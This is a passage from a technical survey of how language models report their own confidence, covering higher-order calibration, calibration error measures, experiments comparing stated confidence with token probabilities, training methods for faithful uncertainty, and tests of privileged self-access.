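Hoarau offers an equivalent condition, that the expected squared distance between the observed frequency and a probability drawn at random from the predictor's output must equal the variance of the output. Although it includes the variance, this condition tests only the mean, because the expected squared distance is always the variance plus (frequency − mean)² and the variance cancels. Epistemic calibration is a useful check that the spread doesn't conceal errors in the mean. Hoarau also presents it as a ground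 for trusting the stated amount of ignorance, but it is not evidence that this amount is correct.

### Learning from several answers to one question

A second, independent label for each scan reveals the spread of probabilities across scans. Two doctors always agree on clear scans, but they agree only half the time on ambiguous ones if each doctor is equally likely to give either label.

Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method. A student who doesn't know an answer can improve a guess by peeking at someone else's, whereas an expert gains nothing by peeking. So they train a model to predict pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. If p(y) is the probability it gives to answer y unaided, and p(y | y) is the probability after it has seen someone else give y, the variance of the true probability of y is

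V(y) = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y)).

For clear scans, seeing one label of "cast" raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 1, so V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For leaning scans, the probability rises to 0.68, so V is 0.09. For ambiguous scans, it doesn't rise, so V is 0. These values of V are the variances in the table.

Johnson and colleagues prove that calibrated predictions of pairs of answers are equivalent to predictions with the right mean and variance (and, with more than two possible answers, the right covariances). Ordinary training methods therefore work once the data contain pairs. When the model is in use, the developer presents the model's own answer as if an expert had given it and measures how far the model's probability for that answer rises, so no expert has to supply an answer.

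The method is promising for language models because they often give an answer a low probability for reasons other than ignorance. Asked about digit 5641 of π, a model may give "That is 7" a low probability because it doesn't know the digit, or because the people it imitates might equally well have replied "Sure, it's an odd number". The two quantities also limit how often an answer can be one that no expert would give. By a standard inequality, the true probability of y is zero in at most V / (V + p(y)²) of the cases with the same output. This bound is half for the clear scans and zero for the ambiguous ones. Johnson and colleagues built tests for such answers and report that the tests reliably detected false statements in an artificial language task, even though the models had never seen a false statement in training.

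All this requires the answers to be independent once the question is fixed. If the two doctors confer, they will agree on ambiguous scans too, and the model will treat chance as ignorance. Ahdritz and colleagues also point out that some outcomes, such as a patient's health, happen only once.

Two answers per question determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities but not their whole distribution. For example, the leaning scans have the same mean (0.5) and variance (0.09) as a set in which 18% of scans have a true probability of 0, 64% have 0.5 and 18% have 1. Even three labels per scan can't distinguish the two sets, because all three are "cast" for 26% of scans in both. With four labels, all four are "cast" for 20.6% of the leaning scans and 22% of the others. In general, k answers per question determine the first k moments of the distribution, which are the averages of p, p²,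 …, pᵏ.

Ahdritz and colleagues call a predictor kth-order calibrated if it correctly predicts how sets of k answers will come out. As k grows, this approaches full higher-order calibration, with a remaining error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. For yes-or-no questions with 100 answers each, their bound on the average error in the probabilities is 0.05. They tested the approach on 10,000 small images, each labelled by at least 50 people. The estimates of chance became more accurate with more labels per image, and going beyond two helped considerably. The images with the largest share of ignorance mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops, which people recognise easily and a better model could learn to recognise. Images with the largest share of chance were mostly of poor quality. However, "chance" here means disagreement among people, who may disagree about a blurred photograph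 even when it has a correct label.

### An error measure that jumps

Even ordinary calibration is awkward to measure, because a tiny change in the predictions can greatly change the measured error. The usual measure groups cases with the same prediction, compares that prediction with how often the event occurred, and averages the absolute difference over all predictions. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, and the event occurs in case B but not in case A. A predictor that gives 0.5 to both has an error of zero, since the event occurs half the time. If it instead gives 0.499 to A and 0.501 to B, the event never occurs when it predicts 0.499 and always occurs when it predicts 0.501, so its error rises to 0.499.

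The jump in calibration error measures a missed opportunity that didn't exist when both predictions were 0.5. A user who acts only on probabilities of at least 0.6 never acts if they take either predictor at face value. But if they had studied the second predictor's record, they would know that the outcome is always 1 when it predicts 0.501, and they would act on that prediction. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that calibration error puts an upper limit on what people can lose by taking predictions at face value, whatever decision they face, as long as the stakes are bounded. The limit is loose, since a user who acts on probabilities above 0.5 loses nothing by trusting the predictions of 0.499 and 0.501, which both lead to the right action.

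In practice, researchers sort predictions into bins, so the measured error depends on where the bins begin. In the example, the measured error is 0.499 if one bin ends and the next starts at 0.5, but zero if a single bin runs from 0.45 to 0.55. Hoarau restates an earlier theorem that the binned measure converges to the true error as the data and the number of bins grow, but the theorem assumes a limit on how steeply the frequency of the outcome can change with the prediction. In the example, that frequency rises from 0 to 1 as the prediction rises by 0.002, so only bins narrower than 0.002 reveal the error wherever they begin.

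A more stable measure is the distance from calibration, which Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues developed in 2023. It is the smallest average change that would make the predictions perfectly calibrated. In the example it is at most 0.001, because moving both predictions back to 0.5 would calibrate them. SmoothECE, by Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran, replaces bins with a weighted average in which nearby predictions count almost as much as identical ones. With a bell-shaped weighting of width 0.05, the smoothed frequency of the outcome at 0.499 is 0.4998, and the error is less than 0.001. Both measures give the two predictors nearly the same score, so they don't reflect the information that a careful user could have extracted.

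The same jump limits what anyone can learn about a predictor's estimates of its own ignorance. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) studies predictors of yes-or-no outcomes that output a mean and a variance. It examines how many questions, each with two independent answers, a researcher needs to measure the errors in the mean and the variance. Without further assumptions, no number is enough in the worst case, because the true frequencies might change abruptly between arbitrarily close predictions, and a finite sample can miss this.

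The solution is to add a little random noise to the predictor's mean and variance before anyone uses them. This blurs abrupt changes enough for a simple polynomial to approximate the true frequencies. The expected error of the researcher's estimate then shrinks in proportion to (log n)^1.5 / √n, where n is the number of questions. Apart from the logarithm, halving the error takes four times as many questions, and no method can do better than 1/√n. The result assumes that the questions are independent draws from one population and that the amount of noise stays fixed. Less noise means a larger error for the same number of questions. The result applies only to the noisy predictor, so the error of the original one remains unknown.

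The same method can correct a predictor as well as measure it. In a simulation with 20,000 questions, it reduced the combined error of a deliberately undertrained ensemble from 0.37 to 0.04. Another simulation showed why a predictor needs to estimate the size of the variance correctly as well as rank cases by it. A clinic had to decide which borderline patients to send to specialists, at a cost. Some patients were ambiguous, and others had a hidden subtype that put their true probability near 0.12 or 0.88. The uncorrected predictor ranked the patients correctly by variance but understated the variance of those with a hidden subtype, so a referral threshold based on cost excluded all the patients with a hidden subtype.

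### Which limits apply to a model's own credence

The limits that come from hidden probabilities mostly disappear when a model describes its own credence. If the credence is the token probability of an answer, a researcher can read it off exactly and needs only one reading per question to check the model's report. A penalty can also make honest reports the model's best strategy. Suppose a researcher asks the model for the probability r that its credence is at least 0.8, then looks up the credence and applies a penalty of (1 − r)² if it is at least 0.8 and r² if it isn't. A model that is 75% sure its credence is at least 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.1875 if it answers 75%, and 0.25 if it answers 50% or 100%. The proof that no loss rewards honesty about the spread fails here because this loss compares the report directly with the credence it describes.

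Whether Hoarau's theorem applies also depends on what the model's stated uncertainty describes. Suppose a model says "about 80%, give or take 10 points". If this describes the true probability that its answer is right, and the model is epistemically calibrated, users learn nothing from "give or take 10 points" about how often such answers are right. If it describes the model's own credence, a researcher can check whether the credence lay between 0.7 and 0.9, and if the model's ranges are too narrow, its credence will sometimes fall outside them.

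These advantages are smaller for candidates that can't be measured directly. If a model's credence is the long-run agreement among its samples, a researcher has to estimate it from repeated answers, as with the doctors. At a true value of 0.8, the estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of 0.04, too large to tell 0.81 from 0.79. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is 0.004. A model can at least answer the same question that many times in separate runs, which no patient can do. Ahdritz and colleagues mention that developers who train a small model to copy a large one have this advantage.

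Second-order calibration error is as unstable as ordinary calibration error. Suppose that in two cases a model gives a 50% probability that its credence is in the upper band, and the credence is in that band in one of them. If the reports shift slightly, to 49.9% where the credence is in the lower band and 50.1% where it is in the upper one, the measured second-order calibration error jumps from zero to 0.499. Reading the credences exactly doesn't prevent this, because the jump comes from how the measure groups the reports. A researcher still has to smooth the measure, or add noise to the reports and accept the drawbacks. Ciosek and colleagues show that their method also estimates ordinary calibration error at the same rate, which is the relevant version here because a credence either lies in a band or doesn't. However, the noise can move a report across a boundary. If a model has to say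 "highly likely" from 0.8 upward and its stated figure is 0.80, symmetrical noise will give it the wrong label about half the time.

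## Experiments comparing stated confidence with token probabilities

A researcher can read the exact token probability of an answer and compare it with the confidence the model states. Most experiments with both numbers test which better predicts whether the answer is right, and the early results conflict. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether proposed answers were true. According to Kim and Kang's summary of later work, Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Miao Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence.

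Predicting whether an answer is correct differs from a model knowing how confident it is, but these experiments measure both stated confidence and token probability for the same answers, and some report the difference between them.

### The same answer after different prompts

Kim and Kang suspected that some of the conflict came from how researchers read token probabilities. They took five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Ministral and Qwen families, and four sets of short questions. Each model wrote its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the guess, the stated probability and the verdict on correctness, and changed only the text before the guess when they read its token score. In the bare version, this text was the question followed by "Answer:", and in the original version it was the prompt that had asked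 for a guess and a probability.

The study measured how often a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. Stated confidence scored 0.702. The token score reached 0.568 in the bare version and 0.757 in the original version, so stated confidence did better in the first comparison and worse in the second, although the model's output is identical in both. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the better measure changed between versions by more than sampling error could explain. The shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

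Most of the change came from telling the model to reply with a short guess and nothing else, which removed the advantage of stated confidence. This is presumably because a model likely to write a full sentence gives a low probability to a bare name, however sure it is of the name. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference. When the models chose a letter from a list of options instead, the shift was small and never altered which measure did better.

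This problem also affects tests of self-knowledge. Compared with the average token scores in Kim and Kang's experiment, a stated confidence of 0.85 would look 70 points too high in the bare version and 12 points too high in the original. The original version is the natural choice because the model produced both numbers with that text in its context. Kim and Kang also recommend the original version when a model scores its own answer to decide whether to give it.

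Stated confidence also varies with how an answer is worded. In a further experiment, Kim and Kang put an answer of their choosing after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. When they replaced one accepted form of a correct answer with the form the question set treats as standard, stated confidence rose by 0.114 on average. The standard form was usually also the one the models would have written themselves. This shift is an error if the model is reporting its credence about, say, who directed a film, but not if it is reporting the probability of a particular string of words, which should differ between two spellings. Correct answers got only 0.056 more than plausible wrong ones. Answers that belonged to another question got 0.183 on average, so the models did distinguish between answers, though not very finely.

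### How far apart the two signals are

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities. Their main results cover five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks under five prompts. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers calculated the token probability by dividing the probability of the chosen letter by the total probability of all the valid letters. They then asked the model in a follow-up message to state its confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1.

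On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each, all five models stated confidence that was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their token probabilities and 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. The pattern held when the follow-up message asked for a percentage instead.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, stated confidence |
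|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

If a model is overconfident at every level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, Mistral-7B's stated confidence averaged about 0.98 and its token probabilities about 0.40. For Gemma-3-4B, the averages were about 0.94 and 0.65. The two models had similar stated confidence, so the gap was larger for Mistral-7B mainly because its token probabilities were lower. On four easier benchmarks, stated confidence and token probabilities had similar calibration errors, and stated confidence sometimes had the smaller error. Karmakar and Chatterjee observe that the worst failures came where a model spread its probability over many options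 but still stated high confidence.

Some of their other results are reasons for caution about the exact figures. Dividing the raw probability by the total for the valid letters changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average, and in one case reduced it from 0.891 to 0.066. Mistral-7B also often failed to give a readable number. With one of the prompts, it gave one in only 0.2% of cases on a film-review sentiment task. The MMLU-Pro results exclude prompts for which a model gave a readable number less than 80% of the time.

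An average gap doesn't show whether a model's stated confidence follows its token probabilities from one question to the next. If a model always overstated its confidence by 40 points, a user could correct this by subtracting 40. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues measured the relation question by question in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions. In a separate query, each model saw the question and its own answer again and chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale.

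The correlation between label and token probability was about 0.3 to 0.4, so a linear relationship between them accounts for only about 9 to 16% of the variation in either. Coarse labels lower a correlation somewhat, but with ten labels the effect is slight unless a model uses only two or three of them.

Kumaran and colleagues also gave the models a chance to decline to answer. In all four models, the labels helped to predict which questions a model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for its token probability. The labels were worse than token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they carry information relevant to the model's behaviour that token probability does not. The weak correlation may therefore show that token probability is an incomplete measure of the model's confidence, as well as that the labels are noisy.

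### What hedging words distinguish

People read "probably" more often than "0.7", and Liu and Cohan measured how much a model's hedges distinguish between levels of confidence. They estimated confidence from agreement among sampled answers instead of token probability, so they could include commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they measured the gap between the model's average confidence when using it and the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

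For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all stood for almost the same level of confidence. The standard deviation of the hedges' average confidence levels was only 8% of the mean, so if the mean were 0.8, most hedges would lie within about 0.06 of it. Always guessing the overall average, whichever hedge the model used, would have led to errors nearly as small.

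Most models ranked their hedges in much the same order across datasets. For GPT-5 the rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. However, Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a type of hedge. When they left it out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So these models distinguish flat statements from hedged ones reliably, but are much less reliable at distinguishing "likely" from "possibly".

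The averages weren't evenly spread within their narrow range. In larger models they tended to form several clusters, which suggests that these models have a few coarse levels of confidence and more words than levels. A user could still learn something from the wording, but not every change in wording would reflect a difference in confidence.

### Reports piled on a few numbers

Numbers allow finer distinctions of confidence than words, but models mostly don't make them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in their answers to about 3,000 questions with a whole number from 0 to 100. No model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers, and the three most common ones made up 78 to 92% of each model's reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and about 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2 most often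 gave 95, which it used for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were correct.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale, telling the model each time that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty. A model that translated an internal confidence of 0.85 into each scale would write 85 on a scale from 0 to 100, 17 on one from 0 to 20, 62 on one from 0 to 73 and 94 on one from 60 to 100. The models did not do this. When the scale started at 60, their reports clustered even closer to the top and were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the scale from 0 to 73, 71 to 83% of the reports were still multiples of five. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's reports fell clearly outside it.

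Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked best for every model they tried, though the gain was small. GPT-5.2's calibration error was 0.05 on this scale and 0.08 on the standard one. They attribute the clustering to how common round numbers are in training text. In two open models, they examined the most probable tokens at the point where the model writes its rating. Multiples of five had over 92% of the probability among these tokens on the standard scale, compared with 67 to 70% on the scale from 0 to 20. So a preference for certain tokens partly determines the rating a model states, whatever its confidence in the answer.

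The clustering may not be a failure of self-knowledge. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal confidence was above 0.995 for 68% of its answers, it reported that confidence correctly by writing 100 each time, and its mistake was being so confident. Dai and Wang compared the reports with correctness, not with the models' internal confidence, so their results don't settle this. Very high token probabilities are common, though. To calibrate GPT-4o's token probabilities, Kumaran and colleagues had to flatten them with a temperature of 4.1. With only two options, this would turn a probability of 0.999 into 0.84, so a stated confidence of 100% could match the raw probability but be 16 points above the flattened one. The flattened probabilities better predicted when GPT-4o would decline to answer, which is some reason to think they are closer to the confidence the model acts on.

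### How a coarse scale creates errors at band edges

A model that knew its credence perfectly would still show errors if it had to report that credence on a coarse scale. Suppose it must choose one of ten equal-width labels, and a researcher converts each label to the middle of its band. The label for 0.8 to 0.9 then becomes 0.85, so a model with a credence of 0.801 or 0.899 is off by almost 0.05 even though it chose the correct label. If the model's credences are spread evenly over the band, the average error is 0.025. With five labels, the average error would be 0.05 and the largest 0.1.

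These errors are largest at the edges of a band, which is also where knowledge should fail according to Williamson's argument. A researcher who plotted error size against distance from an edge would see the error grow towards the edge even in a model with perfect self-knowledge, and could easily mistake this for evidence of anti-luminosity.

Rounding can also put a report in the wrong band. A model with a credence of 0.78 that reports only multiples of five percent will write 80, which falls in the band from 0.8 to 0.9. The same happens to every credence from 0.775 up to 0.8. The model may have had exact access to its credence and lost precision only when it wrote the number down.

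Or the model and its readers may use different thresholds for the same phrase. If a model writes "highly likely" exactly when its credence is at least 0.83, a researcher who sets the threshold at 0.80 will count every answer with a credence between 0.80 and 0.83 as mislabelled. But the model's labels are just as informative as they would be with a threshold of 0.80, and telling readers the model's threshold would correct all the errors.

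Rounding to the nearest five changes a number by at most 2.5 points, and converting ten labels to the middle of their bands changes it by at most 5. Both errors are far too small to explain the gaps of 25 to 60 points that Karmakar and Chatterjee found. A shifted line could in principle produce larger errors, but not in a model that wrote 0.98 for nearly everything, since it would have no line to shift.

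### Measuring the mixed zone around a boundary

Plotting the model's choice of label against its credence avoids the rounding problem. A model with perfect self-knowledge would switch labels at a single point, while one with imperfect self-knowledge would have a mixed zone, a range of credences at which it sometimes chooses one label and sometimes the other. None of the experiments described here reports how errors vary with distance from a band boundary.

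The closest result is Kumaran and colleagues' study of declining to answer, which is also a choice between two options that should depend on confidence. When GPT-4o was free to decline, the chance that it did so fitted the curve

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + exp((c − 77) / 20)),

where c is its flattened token probability in per cent. It was as likely to decline as to answer at 77%. The switch was very gradual. The curve gives a 73% chance of declining at a confidence of 57%, a 27% chance at 97% and still about 24% at complete confidence. If the mixed zone is the range in which the chance falls from 90% to 10%, it would be 88 points wide and run past the end of the scale.

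In another condition, Kumaran and colleagues told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. By the same fitted rule, at a threshold of 80% it needed a confidence of about 99% to be as likely to answer as to decline. So its switch from answering to declining was in the wrong place as well as gradual. DeepSeek gave its confidence and the threshold about equal weight, while GPT-4o gave its confidence nearly twice the weight of the threshold, and Gemma gave its confidence about two thirds the weight of the threshold.

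Much of the 88 points may come from the method rather than from poor self-knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence with one prompt and the choice with another, so that the option of declining would not affect the confidence measure. But GPT-4o's preferred answer among the four changed in 18% of cases under the second prompt, so the recorded confidence in those cases was for an answer it no longer preferred. The second prompt also falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, which gave the model a reason to decline that had little to do with its confidence in the first prompt.

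Taking the confidence from the second prompt creates the opposite problem. Kumaran and colleagues found that the choice to decline then depended almost entirely on confidence, and the mixed zone seemed to nearly vanish. But "decline" was option 5 in that prompt, and the program picked the most probable option, so a low probability for the other four options meant a high probability for declining. Confidence and the choice to decline were largely the same measurement, which made a sharp switch almost guaranteed.

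A proper test needs to measure the token probability and the stated confidence in the same run. The prompt could define "highly likely" as a confidence of at least 0.8 and ask the model to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, followed by either "likely" or "highly likely". The researcher records the probability of the letter and then, at the next step, the probability of each label. Multiple-choice questions keep the probability of an answer from being split over several wordings. If 4,000 questions have letter probabilities spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, each interval of 0.01 contains about 200 of them. If the researcher counts the labels the model writes instead of reading their probabilities, the share of "highly likely" in each interval is accurate to about 3.5 percentage points.

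The plot would show the credence at which the model switches and the width of the mixed zone. The table gives invented example values for both.

| Switch at | Width of the mixed zone | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | The labels follow the token probability almost exactly |
| 0.88 | 0.01 | They follow it, but the model uses a stricter standard than the prompt |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | The labels are unreliable across half the range from 0.7 to 0.9 |
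| None | Whole range | The labels don't depend on this token probability |

A narrow zone would have to pass further checks. The researcher should move the line in the prompt from 0.80 to 0.75 and see whether the switch moves with it, since a model that writes "highly likely" after familiar questions only out of habit would still switch at the same place. Each rewording of a question needs its own measurement, because averaging over rewordings blurs a sharp switch. Flattening the probabilities also moves the switch and changes the width of the zone. If there are only two options, flattening keeps the questions in the same order, so the researcher can also report the zone as a share of all questions, which is the same for raw and flattened probabilities.

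A wide zone would be harder to interpret, because the model might have poor access to the token probability or good access to some other quantity, such as whatever made Kumaran and colleagues' labels predict the choice to decline. A researcher could repeat the plot with agreement among samples or the probability of "true" on the horizontal axis and see which gives the sharpest switch. If one quantity gave a much sharper switch than the rest, that would be a reason to treat it as the one the model's labels describe.

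The test would also need newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 frontier model, appears in two of these studies, but Dai and Wang compared its reports with correctness, and Liu and Cohan compared its hedges with agreement among samples. The experiments that compared stated confidence with token probability used GPT-4o and open models. The gap of 25 to 60 points comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the systems most people now use.

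### What prompting and training change

Better prompts and further training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, but what it becomes accurate about depends on what the prompts or training target. If developers reward a model for stating the chance that it is right, it may learn to forecast its own mistakes without learning anything about its internal confidence. Only training or prompting that targets internal confidence provides evidence about whether a model can report it.

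*MetaFaith* has the second aim. Its prompts describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and as having special access to it, and they make the model's wording fit its internal confidence better by the standards of human readers. Liu and Cohan tried one of these prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, and measured each model's average internal confidence when it used each hedge. The hedges became harder to tell apart by these averages, whose standard deviation fell from 29% of the mean to 13% for Llama and from 22% to 15% for Gemini. The average error on new questions from the same dataset also rose slightly in all four models. So a prompt can bring a model's wording closer to what readers expect without tying each hedge to a more definite level of confidence in the model.

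Training can more directly reward a model for reporting its internal confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had a model write a confidence score after every sentence and rewarded scores that were close to the level of agreement among its sampled answers. They also gave smaller rewards for correct answers and factual calibration, which kept the model from sacrificing accuracy.

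Their main innovation is to ask the model how well it has done. After each response, the model predicts the share of its sentences whose scores are within a set tolerance of its internal confidence. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, and a response has four sentences with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, while the agreement figures are 0.85, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.65. Three of the four scores are close enough, so the true share is 0.75. The quality of the prediction is

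Z = 1 − (predicted share − true share)².

A prediction of 0.95 gives a Z of 0.96, and a prediction of 0.25 gives 0.75. When a response is more faithful than the average for its question, the training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z. The model therefore learns most from faithful responses whose faithfulness it predicted.

This prediction is close to a second-order credence, since it estimates how likely the model's scores are to lie within a certain distance of its confidence. Liu and colleagues report that the method improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. After training on one dataset, the method also worked on other tasks, and the model became better at judging its own performance. This is the most direct evidence so far that training can bring a model's reports closer to its own confidence, as measured by how often its sampled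 answers agree. The results don't show how the model does this. It might learn that questions about obscure people tend to produce scattered answers, which an outsider could learn as well. The training could also narrow the gap by changing the confidence rather than the reports, making the sampled answers agree more often, although the reward for correct answers limits this.

In a second stage, another language model rewrites the response and replaces the scores with suitable hedges. Users may well prefer the result, but the second model chooses the hedges, so they aren't evidence of how the first model would use them, and only the scores are relevant to the first model's self-knowledge.

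*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents CalibSFT, which aims to match stated confidence to correctness. It addresses the clustering of stated confidence that Dai and Wang found, which also appears in models that reason at length before they answer. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they also gave high confidence to wrong answers. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for miscalibration didn't fix this in Qwen3-8B. From an easier benchmark to a harder one, the trained model's success rate dropped by 39.1%, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

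Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model on the basis of responses it has actually written, so it learns little about numbers it hardly ever writes. If the model writes a certain number with probability π, the push towards that number is

π × (expected reward for that number − average expected reward).

If a model solves a problem 40% of the time and can state only 0.95 or 0.40 as its confidence, a squared penalty gives 0.40 an expected advantage of (0.95 − 0.40)², or about 0.30. When the model states 0.40 in one response out of a hundred, training pushes it towards 0.40 with a strength of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.30, or about 0.003. When it states 0.40 in one response out of five, the push is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.30, which is about 16 times as strong. A model that starts by nearly always stating 0.95 can therefore keep doing so for a long time, even though a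 lower number would earn a higher expected reward.

CalibSFT comes before the reinforcement learning and teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. Wang and colleagues sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones, so the average target is 0.6, the same as the success rate. They choose training examples so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns to state the target after all of these responses but learns to imitate the reasoning only from the correct ones. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, this first stage lowered calibration error and helped stated confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

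The two training methods can push a model's stated confidence in opposite directions. The table shows the confidence each would teach the model to state, ignoring the smaller rewards in Liu and colleagues' method.

| Answer | CalibSFT (correctness) | Metacognitive feedback (agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and 30 of 50 samples give it | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, and the other 20 samples give it | 0.30 | 0.40 |
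| Wrong, and all 50 samples give it | 0 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the model would give the same wrong answer every time. A user deciding whether to trust that answer is better off with the model trained by CalibSFT. But when that model states a confidence near 0, the number is an error as a report of its own confidence, because the model would never give a different answer. The overconfident 1.00 counts as a success by this standard.

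## Tests of whether models know their own confidence better than outsiders do

Suppose someone asks a model when an obscure Victorian botanist was born. The model gives the most likely year a probability of 0.15 and states a confidence of 20%. The report is nearly faithful, but anyone who read the question could have guessed that a model would be unsure. If a researcher mixes questions about botanists with questions about US presidents, a model can produce reports that follow its confidence closely just from how hard each question looks.

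As a control, researchers can test whether a model's reports predict its own probabilities better than another model's reports do. The most informative questions are those on which the model's confidence differs from what an outsider would expect from the question. If the botanist's birth year happened to appear often in the training text, the model might give it a probability of 95%. An outsider would still guess that the model's confidence was about 20%, so a model that reports 90% probably has information that the outsider lacks. Researchers call this advantage privileged self-access.

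### Near-identical models as outsiders

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran this control on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They studied grammar because a researcher can measure a model's preference between two sentences, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", directly from the probabilities:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

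They also asked each model which sentence was better, using eight different prompts, and measured how strongly it preferred one reply to the other. They analyzed the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so its replies may fit its own probabilities best even if it has no special access to them. Song and colleagues therefore included twins, which are versions of one model whose training started from different random numbers. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its replies should fit them better than they fit its twin's probabilities.

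The models showed no such advantage. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than those of its twins or of other models in its family, and the correlation with unrelated models was only 0.03 lower. Even within a single model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, so the replies accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in its preferences. The models judged grammar well by both methods, so they understood the questions. In a second experiment, the models chose between two words to continue a text. Some of the texts were nonsense or random words, with no correct answer that could make the models agree, but the result was the same.

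The statistical test may be too strict, though. Song and colleagues looked for an advantage beyond what the similarity between two models predicts. Suppose a model's replies are a noisy reading of its own preferences and nothing else, and correlate with those preferences at 0.20. If another model's preferences correlate with the first model's at 0.9, the replies will correlate with the other model's preferences at 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18. Similarity predicts the whole difference between 0.20 and 0.18, so the test would find no self-access even though the replies came entirely from the model's own preferences. In the actual data, unrelated models fitted the replies slightly better than their similarity predicted, which suggests that the replies draw on knowledge the models share. Part of the weak correlation may also arise because a preference between sentences is not quite the same as a credence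 that one of them is grammatical.

### Models trained to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that, after further training, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did. They trained each model on 30,000 questions about what it would say, such as what the second letter of its answer to a given prompt would be. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested how well both predicted the first model's behavior on new tasks.

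| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predict their own behavior better than the other model does, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. More data didn't remove the advantage, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama barely improved after about 10,000 examples.

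Another of their results bears more directly on confidence. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that its answer's second letter is "a". On a task like this, Llama's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 afterwards. Training on another model's behaviour instead reduced the error only to 21.3 points. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so Llama couldn't have learned from them how likely its other answers were. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out internally what it would answer and then computes the requested property from that.

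They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although they hadn't trained it to predict the new behaviour.

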